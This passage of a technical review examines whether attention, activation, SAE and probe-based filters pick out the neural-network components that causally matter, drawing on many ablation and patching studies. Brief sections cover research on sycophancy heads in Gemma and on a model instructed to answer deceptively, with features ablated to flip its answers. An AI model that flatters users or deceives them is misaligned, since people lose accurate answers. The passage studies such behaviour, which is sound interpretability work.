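A looser threshold wouldn't have helped, because L3H15 also fails the selectivity threshold of 2 that Xu recommends for researchers who care most about recall. Xu recommends 2 because it keeps every head with a selectivity of 10 or more and still removes most of the others. This measures recall of heads with a strong induction pattern, not of heads that matter. The same applies to the finding in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* that the screen recovers two-thirds of the final circuit within the first 2 per cent of training, because the final circuit is defined there as whatever passes the screen at the end of training.

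Other heads in OLMoE suggest how a head can drop off the shortlist but still matter. L6H1's induction selectivity fell from 156 early in training to 1 by the end, when it had become a duplicate-token head like L3H15. Zeroing it still caused a 3.1-point drop. L10H2 also lost much of its induction pattern but became an attention sink, and zeroing it caused a drop of only 0.3 points.

Xu's explanation for this is that duplicate-token heads perform an earlier step of induction, finding the previous occurrence of the current token. This is plausible, but Xu infers what the heads do from where they attend. The ablations show that the heads matter, but not which later heads use their output.

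The low starting accuracy is a further reason for caution. In an appendix to *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, one random ablation in Pythia raised accuracy on repeated sequences from 4 to 36 per cent. Eight more random sets gave results between 0.7 and 28 per cent. With only one random control, the same result could therefore look strong or weak depending on which set was chosen. The result for L3H15 is more trustworthy because it has four to eight random controls, but it would be stronger on a test the model usually passes.

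Xu found this head through a second attention pattern rather than by sampling the rejected heads, so it is unknown how many others the screen missed in OLMoE.

### Does the pattern appear when the head starts to matter?

If a head's attention pattern reliably indicated its importance, the two should develop together during training. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) took heads with a clear pattern at the end of training and ablated them at earlier checkpoints, with five random sets of heads for comparison.

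Xu found that after 2 billion tokens of training, the heads in OLMo that would later become attention sinks had a selectivity of 0.6 for the first token, meaning they gave it less attention than an even spread would. Yet ablating them lowered accuracy by 6.1 standard deviations more than ablating random heads. In Pythia, by contrast, the heads that would become previous-token heads already had a selectivity of 74 after about 1 billion tokens, but ablating them did no harm, and the model's loss improved by 5.4 standard deviations relative to ablating random heads.

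Xu describes the OLMo result as the heads' function appearing before their attention pattern. A simpler explanation is that these heads did something else at first and became attention sinks later. The test can't rule this out, because it measures only whether the model depends on the heads, not what they do. Either way, a researcher who screened that checkpoint for first-token attention would have skipped heads that the model was using.

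The differences in standard deviations are less impressive than they look. With only five random sets, the true spread could be nearly three times the measured one, which would reduce 6.1 standard deviations to about 2. The study's general procedure also doesn't require the random heads to come from the same layers as the heads under test, so depth could explain some of the difference.

The same study tests co-activation, another signal that takes little compute to measure. For each prompt, Xu records whether each head's strongest attention weight is above or below its usual level, then groups heads whose weights tend to rise and fall together. This doesn't require guessing where an important head should attend. In Pythia and OLMo, ablating the chosen group did more damage than ablating random heads in all four tests, although Xu rates one as a weak pass. The method still depends partly on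 attention patterns, because Xu used selectivity labels to decide which group to test.

The method failed in OLMoE. On natural text, clear groups of heads appeared only after Xu divided the prompts by the experts they activated. The best candidate was a group of 22 heads that behaved alike on one subset of the prompts, where the grouping signal was 3 standard deviations stronger than in random divisions of the same prompts. But ablating these heads improved the model's predictions on average, lowering the loss by 0.65 on that subset and by 1.25 on the other prompts.

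### Where the induction score works

The best evidence for attention filters comes from induction itself. Xu zeroed every head with an induction selectivity of at least 50 and compared the result with a random set from the same layers:

| Model | Heads zeroed | Accuracy before | After | With random heads zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
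| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

In Pythia and OLMo, three heads accounted for nearly all of the ability, and disabling random heads did no damage. The drop in OLMo was large as a percentage but small in absolute terms, from 20 correct answers in 2,000 to one. In OLMoE, disabling random heads did almost three-quarters as much damage as disabling the selected ones. Xu suggests that the random set included other heads involved in induction. If so, the filter had missed them.

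A model the size of GPT-2 small gives firmer evidence, because its accuracy before ablation is 16 per cent. Xu found that ablating any one of three induction heads in this model lowered accuracy by between 5 and 10 points. The finding also holds on web text, not just random tokens. At positions where the next word had appeared earlier, ablating OLMoE's four induction heads reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as ablating random heads. Selecting heads by attention also worked for the copying heads that Erramilli chose for ObserverBench.

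It makes sense that the filter does well here, because the induction score measures whether a head attends to the token the model is about to output, and Xu calculates it on the same kind of sequence as the causal test. This attention pattern is almost a description of the task, whereas for the naming task the researcher has to guess which of several possible patterns the model relies on.

Even for induction, the top-scoring heads can be an incomplete set. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured this in GPT-2 small with prompts that contain a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The model can't predict the first block, but it can predict the second by copying. Its ability to copy is therefore the difference in average loss:

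induction gain = loss on the first block − loss on the second block

Holding the five known induction heads at their average output removed 60.8 per cent of this gain. Wang then tested 30 heads, including those five, chosen using only the model's weights. The selection was based on how well the directions one head writes to match the directions another reads from. Ablating all 30 removed 94.7 per cent of the gain, while ablating random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9 per cent.

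The five heads therefore produce much of the behavior, and a study that claimed only this would be right. But the other 25 contribute something the five don't. Wang reports that each of the 25 has almost no effect on its own, so testing heads one at a time would probably have missed them too.

### When the behaviour is broader than the pattern

A filter can also find the right heads for a narrow behaviour but the wrong ones for a broader behaviour with a similar name. Induction heads, which copy earlier tokens, were an early explanation for in-context learning, a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. But copying isn't enough to complete the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", because the answer, "small", doesn't appear in it.

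*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task, such as "give the opposite". Researchers find function-vector heads by activation patching. They take a head's average output on prompts with correct examples, insert it into prompts with scrambled answers, and measure how much more likely the right answer becomes. Across 12 models, accuracy on tasks with a few examples depended mainly on function-vector heads, especially in the larger models. Someone who used the induction score to find the heads behind this ability would have tested mostly the wrong ones.

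The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because they were selected by a causal test on similar tasks, while the induction heads were selected by their attention pattern on random tokens. But that difference in selection method is what matters when choosing a filter. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training. Like L6H1 in OLMoE, these heads had lost the induction pattern but remained important.

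Some behaviours have no obvious attention pattern to look for. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, in the model Gemma-2-9B-it. They used attention measures to suggest which heads might be involved and ablation to check. The head that ranked highest for specificity in the ablations, L30H7, did not stand out on any of the attention measures.

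This example is weaker than it first appears. Jain and colleagues define the specificity ratio as the damage from zeroing a head divided by the damage from replacing its output with an average. A high ratio seems to mean that the average is a fairly good substitute for the head's real output, because averaging does much less damage than zeroing, but they interpret it as a sign that the average can't substitute. L30H7 may supply a nearly constant signal that later layers need. The study also covers only one model, and even the most important heads for one form of sycophancy together accounted for less than 5 per cent of their layer's causal effect.

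A researcher can work out in advance which token an induction head has to attend to, but it is hard to say which token a head should attend to if that head makes a model more agreeable.

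## Does a strong or selective activation mark the units that matter?

Researchers can also rank units by how they respond to different inputs, which avoids having to guess where an important head should attend. They run the model on many inputs, record the activation of each neuron or SAE feature, and shortlist the ones that stand out. A magnitude filter keeps units with a high average activation, and a frequency filter keeps those that are active most often. A selectivity filter keeps units that respond mainly to one kind of input. For networks that sort inputs into classes, a common index is

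selectivity = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*)

where *a* is the unit's average activation on the class that excites it most and *b* is its average on all the other classes. A unit that averages 6 on pictures of cats and 2 on other pictures scores 4/8, or 0.5. A unit that responds only to cats scores 1.

These scores measure what activates a unit, but not how the unit affects the output. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that researchers often assume that a neuron with a striking response is responsible for a clearly defined part of the network's behaviour.

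### Why a large activation can have a small effect

A unit affects the output only through the later layers that read it. In the simplest case, the effect of removing a unit is its activation multiplied by a weight:

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 10 | 0.5 |
| Change in the output per unit of activation | 0.02 logits | 2 logits |
| Effect of removing the unit | 0.2 logits | 1 logit |

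Unit A's activation is 20 times as large as unit B's, so a magnitude filter would rank unit A first, but removing unit B changes the output five times as much as removing unit A. Measuring activations alone can't show this, because the difference comes from weights later in the network.

The size of the activation is arbitrary for some neurons, such as ReLU neurons, which output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 would move it to the top of a magnitude ranking without changing the network's output. The selectivity index is a ratio, so this rescaling doesn't affect it. But the index doesn't account for the outgoing weights, and if those are zero, even a perfectly selective neuron has no effect on the output.

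How often a feature is active depends on which inputs the researcher uses. Suppose one feature is active on one token in a thousand and adds 3 logits to an answer when active, while another is active on half of all tokens and adds 0.01. The second has the larger average effect over all tokens (0.005 logits against 0.003), but on a prompt where both are active, the first has 300 times the effect.

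A unit's effect depends on both the size of its activation and its weights, so filtering by activation size would work well if the weights varied little between units. Finding out whether they do requires tests on real networks.

### Selective units in image networks

Much of the early evidence comes from image classifiers. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, studied a small network for handwritten digits, a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a larger one for ImageNet. In the convolutional networks, a unit was a feature map, the response of one filter across the whole image. They computed each unit's selectivity index, then set the unit to zero and measured how much worse the network did on test images.

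Selectivity was a poor predictor of how much damage ablating a unit caused. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 for the digits network and −0.428 for CIFAR-10, where the more selective feature maps tended to matter less. On ImageNet, ablating highly selective feature maps did no more harm than ablating the others. The selectivity index is low for a unit that carries a little information about every class, so Morcos and colleagues repeated the analysis with mutual information, which does count that information, and got similar results.

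But they measured damage across all classes together, which can hide large losses in single classes. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) ablated units in a network that recognises 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Overall accuracy is an average over 365 classes, so a 23-point loss in one of them lowers it by about 0.06 points.

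Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity poorly predicts how much its removal lowers overall accuracy. But the more selective a unit was, the more its removal tended to lower accuracy on the class it affected most. The worst of 365 results will look bad partly by chance, though with 200 test images per class, the drop for youth hostels amounts to about 46 images, too many to be noise. More than half of the units in the same layer lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when removed.

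So the two studies are compatible, and the usefulness of a selectivity filter depends on the behaviour being studied. Most circuit studies cover one narrow behaviour, so they are closer to the second case. Zhou's team also found that the sum of the absolute values of a unit's weights, which doesn't depend on activations, predicted both kinds of damage.

### Training networks to be less selective

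Both studies ablated one unit at a time in a trained network, which has two problems. First, backup units can hide a unit's importance. Amjad, Liu and Geiger got the same result as Morcos's team when they ablated single units, but selectivity seemed useful when they ablated many units cumulatively. Second, the rest of the network learned its weights with the ablated unit present. Ablation therefore measures how losing the unit affects this particular network, which doesn't settle whether the network needed to learn selective units.

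Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, dealt with both problems by changing the training. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error − *α* × average selectivity

A negative *α* penalizes selectivity in every layer except the output layer. Spare copies of a selective unit can't make up for its loss, because they are penalized too. Since the penalty applies from the start of training, the network can learn a different solution.

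They trained 20 networks at each setting. For ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as with no penalty, and below 0.10 it fell steadily. For ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, selectivity could be reduced by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of roughly 2 points. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy much more, to about 25 per cent on Tiny ImageNet at the strongest setting.

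The penalty might have spread selectivity over combinations of units instead of removing it. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching for the most selective linear combinations of units. These combinations also became less selective as the penalty increased, except in the last two convolutional layers, where their selectivity hardly changed. The penalty therefore seems to have reduced selectivity in most of the network, while combinations of units close to the output still separated the classes.

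The training experiment is good evidence that an image classifier doesn't need highly selective units. It is weaker evidence about whether to filter for them, because an ordinary network may rely heavily on its selective units even if different training would have let it do without them. Ablation tests more directly what an existing model uses, which is what a researcher choosing components to test needs to know. The training experiment does remove one reason for trusting the filter, that networks wouldn't learn so many selective units unless they needed them.

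### SAE features that respond and SAE features that act

In language models, the same question comes up when researchers choose SAE features. They usually pick features by looking at the text that activates them. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, separate this from what a feature does by giving it two scores. Both use a list of the 20 tokens that the feature's direction would promote most if it acted directly on the prediction. The input score compares this list with the tokens that activate the feature:

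input score = share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are on the list

The output score requires a small intervention. The model gets a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and the researchers turn the feature up strongly. They then take whichever token on the list the model ranks highest:

strength = (1 − the token's rank / vocabulary size) × the token's probability

output score = strength with the feature turned up − strength without

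One feature in layer 8 activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Turning it up moderately has no visible effect on the topic, and turning it up further makes the model repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and turning it up by the right amount makes the model write fluent sentences about hair.

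Arad's team computed input and output scores for 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. Most features had at least one score close to zero, and only a few scored high on both, though the paper shows this only in a plot, without a count. High input scores usually appeared in the first half of the network and high output scores in the last third. Features in between tended to score low on both. Some of these probably work by influencing later features, which the output score would miss unless the influence happened to affect the 20 tokens on the list.

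Steering, which means pushing a model's text towards a chosen concept by changing its activations, is a practical test of the output score. The table shows results on AxBench, a steering benchmark that scores text from 0 to 2, for two layers of Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as first reported by the benchmark's creators | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun by Arad and colleagues without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
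| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but that is relative to the first row. The filter improved the score over their own rerun by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and only 1.2 in layer 31. The filtered average also appears to leave out concepts whose feature scored badly, while the averages for the other methods include every concept. Selecting by output score clearly helps, but probably by less than the reported two- to threefold.

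Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, studied methods that steer with many features at once. Most of these methods rank features by how much their average activation or activation frequency differs between wanted and unwanted text, then use the top *k*. As *k* rose from 100 to 1,500, steering improved at first and then levelled off or got worse. The researchers also tried keeping the top 50 features and drawing 50 more at random from those ranked just below, down to about rank 150. Some of the 32 random draws steered better than the top 100.

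This shows that the top 100 wasn't the best available set, but not much more. If the features around the cut-off are about equally useful, some of the 32 draws should beat the top 100 by chance. Every draw also kept the top 50, so the experiment doesn't test whether the top of the ranking is sound.

Liu and colleagues blame feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several similar features. Some of these features respond strongly and rank high, while others rank low even though they would steer just as well. Their remedy starts with the top-ranked features and adds others that point in similar directions. It raised the average success rate in all 24 comparisons they report, but the median gain was about 1.2 percentage points and the largest was 4.5. The added features come from a somewhat longer shortlist based on the same ranking, so the remedy can't recover a feature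 that ranked very low.

### Do features that rarely fire matter more?

A frequency filter keeps the features that fire most often, on the assumption that they matter more. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, compared four types of SAE and found that in three of them, how often features fire correlated negatively with whether they count as causal (−0.70 to −0.10). For the fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features at each token, the correlation was +0.74. On these figures, a frequency filter would tend to discard the causal features in the first three types and keep them in TopK.

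But the causal label is itself the result of a filter. Sarkar and Deka used a form of attribution patching, which multiplies a feature's activation by a gradient, instead of ablating or patching each feature. Elsewhere in the paper, they count the top 2 per cent of features as causal. In their checks, this score had a rank correlation of 0.84 with exact activation patching, but only 0.36 with the effect of setting a feature to zero and 0.19 with the effect of replacing it with its average. The last correlation could be due to chance.

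So the finding relates one quick score to another. It suggests that features that rarely fire tend to get high gradient scores, but does not show whether removing them would do more damage. The positive result for TopK may also come partly from how the score and the SAE are designed, because activation size is a factor in the gradient score, and Sarkar and Deka think TopK's selection rule ties how often a feature fires to how strongly it fires. In another experiment, they replaced the part of the SAE that decides which features fire with a random version, so nearly all of them fired. The number of "causal" features rose from 328 to 3,040, although the language model was the same.

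The correlations are also surprisingly large. If only 2 per cent of features carry a label, the rank correlation between having that label and firing rate can't normally exceed about 0.24 in magnitude. The published values may therefore compare the 20 SAEs with each other, or use a looser label. If they compare whole SAEs, they are little evidence of which features a frequency filter would remove from a single SAE.

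### Explained variance is not causal effect

Researchers can also judge a shortlist by how much of the activation it accounts for. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) did this for the naming task in GPT-2 small. He trained an SAE on the activations at the last position in layer 9 and found features that responded to particular names. A typical feature had an average activation above 30 when its name was the right answer and below 7 when it was the wrong one. Fifteen of these features explained 30.7 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 99.7 per cent for the full SAE.

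The fifteen features explain 31 per cent of the variance, but that figure doesn't measure their share of the effect on the model's choice of name. Explained variance weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, regardless of how later layers use it. Suppose an activation varies along two directions, with a variance of 99 in the first and 1 in the second, and only the second affects the answer. A feature that captures the first direction explains 99 per cent of the variance but has no effect on the answer, which depends entirely on the direction that accounts for the other 1 per cent. Munigety's prompts also varied in place, object and word order, so much of the other 69 per cent may have nothing to do with choosing a name.

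Ablating all fifteen features at once, however, reduced the right name's average lead over the wrong one by only about 10 per cent, from 3.71 logits to 3.33, and the model still chose the right name on 98.4 per cent of prompts. Munigety concludes that the model has other ways to do the task. That may be so, but the test is milder than it sounds, because each prompt has only one right name and most of the fifteen features are for other names, so they contribute little on that prompt anyway.

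He also compared selectivity with causal effect in ten of the features and found a correlation of −0.56, meaning that more selective features tended to have smaller effects. With ten features, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.88 to +0.11, so there may be no relationship at all. The effects are also unstable. Ablating the feature for "Sid", the most selective of the ten, caused a drop of 0.34 logits in this comparison and 0.85 in the baseline for another test. All ten had already passed a selectivity filter, so the comparison can't show how they differ from features that failed it.

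A test with reworded prompts is more informative because it compares the same features across wordings. Munigety changed the sentences to a form like "After Anna and Mark arrived at the park, it was Mark who handed a book to". The ten features still fired almost as strongly, with average activations of 27 to 44, compared with 28 to 52 before. But the average effect of ablating one fell by more than half, from 0.89 logits to 0.42.

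The shortlist also depended on the names in the prompts. When Munigety tried eight new names, the three features that responded most strongly to them had not made the top ten.

### When very large activations distort the causal test

Explained variance is even less informative in models with massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions of the residual stream at certain tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that these activations can put up to 99.9 per cent of the variance along a single direction. An SAE can then score very well by reproducing that direction and little else. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction.

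Massive activations can also distort a ranking based on ablation. Delisle and Tan set each feature to zero in the SAE's reconstruction, measured how much worse the model's predictions became, and took the 50 features with the largest effects. Then they looked for the same features in a second SAE, trained on the same activations from a different random start. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 had no close match, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

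This comparison tests only whether features recur. These 50 strongly active features do have causal effects, the largest measured in the whole SAE, but many of these effects come from the way the SAE happens to divide up the dominant direction. Suppose the activation to be reproduced is (10, 0), where the first number is the dominant direction. An SAE can build it from one feature that contributes (5, 20) and another that contributes (5, −20). Removing the first leaves (5, −20), which has a large error in a direction where the original activation was zero. The model's predictions get worse, so the feature looks important, but a second SAE could build the same activation from a completely different pair.

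Delisle and Tan tested this explanation by removing only the part of each feature that lies outside the dominant direction. In four models, this alone caused 88 to 100 per cent of the damage.

Features aligned with the dominant direction can keep useful ones off a shortlist. In a test of grammar, Delisle and Tan chose five of the top 50 features and patched them to try to make the model switch between "is" and "are". This never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. They then excluded the aligned features, which were less than 4 per cent of the total, and chose from the new top 50. The success rate rose to 9 per cent in GPT-2, 32 per cent in Pythia and 4 per cent in Qwen. A magnitude filter would probably favour the same unhelpful features, because they reproduce the largest activations.

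The problem doesn't affect every model. In two Gemma 2 models, where the dominant direction accounts for 70 to 78 per cent of the variance, around nine in ten of the top 50 features recurred. The problem also depends on the kind of ablation. When Delisle and Tan replaced a feature's activation in GPT-2 with another of its own positive values instead of zero, 83 per cent of the top 50 had a match in the second SAE. With the same change in Pythia-1.4B, only 27.5 per cent did.

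## Does a successful probe show where to intervene?

Activation filters score one unit at a time, so they can miss information spread over many units, none of which stands out. A probe can find this information because it learns to combine all the numbers in an activation vector. Researchers often train a probe at every layer or head and intervene where its accuracy is highest. But high accuracy shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it, and components where probes do poorly can still change the output.

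### How a probe produces a shortlist

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of an activation vector and turns it into a probability:

*p* = sigmoid(*θ* · *x*)

Here *x* is the activation vector, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights *θ* until *p* is high for examples with the property and low for the rest. The researcher then measures accuracy on examples left out of training. The weights also define a direction in activation space, because moving *x* along *θ* raises *p*. So a probe gives researchers a score for ranking components and a direction in which to change them.

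Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used probes to make the language model LLaMA-7B more truthful. They started with 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and attached true and false answers to make 5,918 pairs. For each attention head, they trained a probe to tell the true pairs from the false ones using the head's output at the last token. Many heads did no better than chance, and the best reached 83.3 per cent. They ranked the heads by this accuracy and, in their chosen setting, pushed the outputs of the top 48 while the model wrote its answers:

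new output = old output + *α* × *σ* × *d*

The vector *d* has length one, *σ* is the standard deviation of the head's activations along *d*, and *α* sets the strength of the intervention.

The best direction to push activations was the vector from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones. It raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers from 30.5 to 42.3 per cent. Pushing along the probe's own weights gave only 34.8 per cent, and random directions gave 31.2.

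The evidence for the choice of heads is weaker than the evidence for the direction. Pushing every head gave 35.4 per cent, which suggests that pushing fewer heads works better, but the main comparisons don't include a test of 48 random heads. The push is also the same at every token, so it amounts to adding one fixed vector to the residual stream at each layer. The improvement shows that later layers respond to these vectors, but not that the model normally relies on the selected heads to tell the truth.

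### Did the probe find the information or learn the task?

A flexible probe with enough training data can learn a task largely by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their probes read activations from ELMo, an earlier language model, and labelled each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that it kept in all sentences. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They then calculated

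probe selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

This is a different quantity from the selectivity of a head or neuron.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The more flexible probe scored 0.1 points higher on the real task but more than 20 points higher on the control, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. The control can also change which layer a researcher picks. Probes on layer 1 are more accurate, but those on layer 2 are more selective, possibly because individual words are easier to recognise from layer 1.

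*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this control task is unlike real language, where a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. In the control, each word always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise the labels. The control therefore tests only for memorisation, and other tasks have other shortcuts.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the control to test for a different shortcut. Its probes predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, on a scale where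 chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Because these probes are trained on the results of interventions, they are more relevant to choosing where to intervene, but training them requires running many patches.

Even a probe that passes every control may detect information the model doesn't use. Control tasks test only the probe, so finding out what the model uses requires changing the activations.

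### Removing what the probe reads

Yanai Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021 with a method called amnesic probing, which removes the information a probe has found and measures whether the model's behaviour changes. For a single direction *v* of length one, the removal is

new activation = *h* − (*h* · *v*) *v*

After *v* is removed, every activation is zero along that direction, so a probe that reads only *v* can no longer tell examples apart. Because any removal might do some damage, Elazar's team compared the effect with removing the same number of random directions. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues recount in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) that the amnesic experiments showed a probe's performance need not correlate with how important the property is to the task.

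If removing a probe's direction doesn't change the behaviour, the model may still be using the same information in another direction. Li and colleagues trained a second truth probe at right angles to the first, and it still did better than chance, so removing the first direction would leave some of the information in place. *Refit the Probe* (2026) states in its full title that ablating a single direction "is not a necessity test". Researchers can check for remaining information by training a new probe after the removal and seeing whether it still succeeds.

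### Two opposite errors in a network that counts

Filtering components with a probe can select ones that don't affect the model's output and reject ones that do. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both errors in a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into square patches and treats each one as a token. The model bases its prediction on an extra token, CLS, which gathers information from the patches. Huang and Chang trained a 12-layer model to count between one and ten black shapes, which it did perfectly on test images. They then trained probes to read the total from single tokens and compared the results with those from activation patching.

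Suppose one image contains objects A and B, and another contains only A. Copying B's token from the first image into the empty space in the second changes the model's answer from 1 to 2, but only in early layers. In the middle layers, replacing A's token in the second image with A's token from the first also changes the answer from 1 to 2, even though both images contain A. By then, A's token must carry information about the rest of the image.

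| Token | Where probes read the total with about 90% accuracy or more | Where patching changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| An object present in both images | Final layers | Middle layers |
| CLS | Middle layers onwards | Final layers |

A researcher who picked object tokens by probe accuracy would test them in the final layers and find no effect. This result would show that the choice was bad, but the researcher would still miss the middle-layer tokens, which do have an effect.

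After the last layer of a standard vision transformer, an object token can clearly encode the total and still not affect the answer, because the classifier reads only CLS and no attention remains to move information there from other tokens. Huang and Chang suggest that CLS has little effect in the middle layers because later attention is still writing new information into it, though they call this explanation preliminary.

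Further patches suggest why the probes did badly on the middle layers. When Huang and Chang copied an object's token from a three-object image into a one-object image, the answer rose to 2 but never to 3. The token seems to carry a signal that there are more objects, but not the exact number. A probe that must choose among ten totals gains little accuracy from such a signal, and one trained to distinguish "more" from "fewer" might have done better. The dataset also had only 750 training images for vectors of 768 numbers, which makes weak signals hard to learn.

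A better probe might have caught these tokens, but a researcher has to decide what to probe for before knowing what the component contributes. The study covers one trained model and 20 pairs of images.

### Does a more accurate probe mean a stronger effect?

Language models can also encode an answer without giving it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts that assign "apple" to one key and "banana" to another, with hundreds of filler tokens after each, and then ask for the first key's word. When Qwen2.5-3B gave the wrong candidate word with 256 filler tokens, a probe on the final layer recovered the right one 74 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent by chance. The model may still have used this information, because the final layer feeds directly into the prediction. The right word may have had a high score that another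 word narrowly beat.

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) found directions for facts such as "part of France" and used them to test both decoding and intervention. They measured decoding accuracy as the share of items for which these directions picked out the right category. To test intervention, they subtracted the France direction from the activations for "Paris", added the Germany direction, and checked whether the model's output now favored Germany.

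Edits using the probe directions clearly had an effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, 56 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 0.14 per cent for random directions of the same size. But probes with similar accuracies could have very different success rates when used for editing. For categories of living things, Llama 3.2 3B had a probe accuracy of 90 per cent and an edit success rate of 65 per cent, while Qwen3 14B had 80 per cent and 12 per cent.

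Sakata and colleagues tested four models on five subjects. Across the 20 combinations, the published probe accuracies and intervention success rates have a correlation of about 0.62. Most of that correlation comes from one subject, research topics, which had the lowest accuracy in every model and very low success rates. Without it, the correlation is about 0.14. In these data, interventions rarely worked where the probe was poor, but among good probes, accuracy hardly predicted how well an intervention would work.

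Accuracy can also understate how much worse a simpler method performs. In Llama 3.1 8B, using one shared mapping for all subjects and levels instead of a separate one for each lowered accuracy from 0.75 to 0.66, but it lowered the success rate by more than a third, from 0.56 to 0.36.

### Which features carry the probe's effect?

Even when a probe's direction affects the model, a researcher may want to know which SAE features are responsible. Tiwari and colleagues studied this in Gemma-2-9B, which they instructed to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. A probe in layer 20 separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. The researchers ranked 16,384 features by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe's. They also ranked the features by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to each one, which they estimated using gradients.

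The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.10. Their top 100 features had 12 in common, when chance would give fewer than one. So alignment with the probe was informative, but it missed most of the features that the gradient ranking favoured. Neither ranking measures the effect of an intervention, so Tiwari and colleagues also ablated several sets of 16 features and counted how often the model's answer flipped:

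| Features ablated | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Chosen using both probe alignment and activation | 17.6% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Highest in the gradient ranking | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

The rate reached 27 per cent with 54 features from the top of both rankings. In the paper's headline comparison, it was 6 per cent for features that only the probe ranked highly and 1 per cent for random ones. The difference was much smaller when the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and measured their effects on the other half. Features high in both rankings then flipped 12.2 per cent of answers, compared with 8.5 per cent for features that only the probe ranked highly.

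The first row of the table shows that the probe was more useful than the alignment ranking suggests. A feature's contribution to the probe's output is

contribution = activation × (probe direction · feature direction)

The alignment ranking uses only the second factor. To include both, Tiwari and colleagues trained a set of weights to reproduce the probe's output from as few features as possible. Only three of the resulting 16 features were also among the 16 most closely aligned with the probe. Ablating the resulting features flipped nearly three times as many answers as ablating the most aligned ones, and almost as many as removing the whole probe direction, which flipped 18.1 per cent. The training did not use the model's answers, so the high flip rate isn't due to selecting features for their effect on those answers.

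However, these features may have little to do with deception. For 16 features from the top of both rankings, 86 of the 90 flips were from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent. The ablation made the model lean towards "False" instead of making it more honest. The main results also come from one layer of one model with one SAE.

### Choosing heads by probe accuracy or by effect on the output

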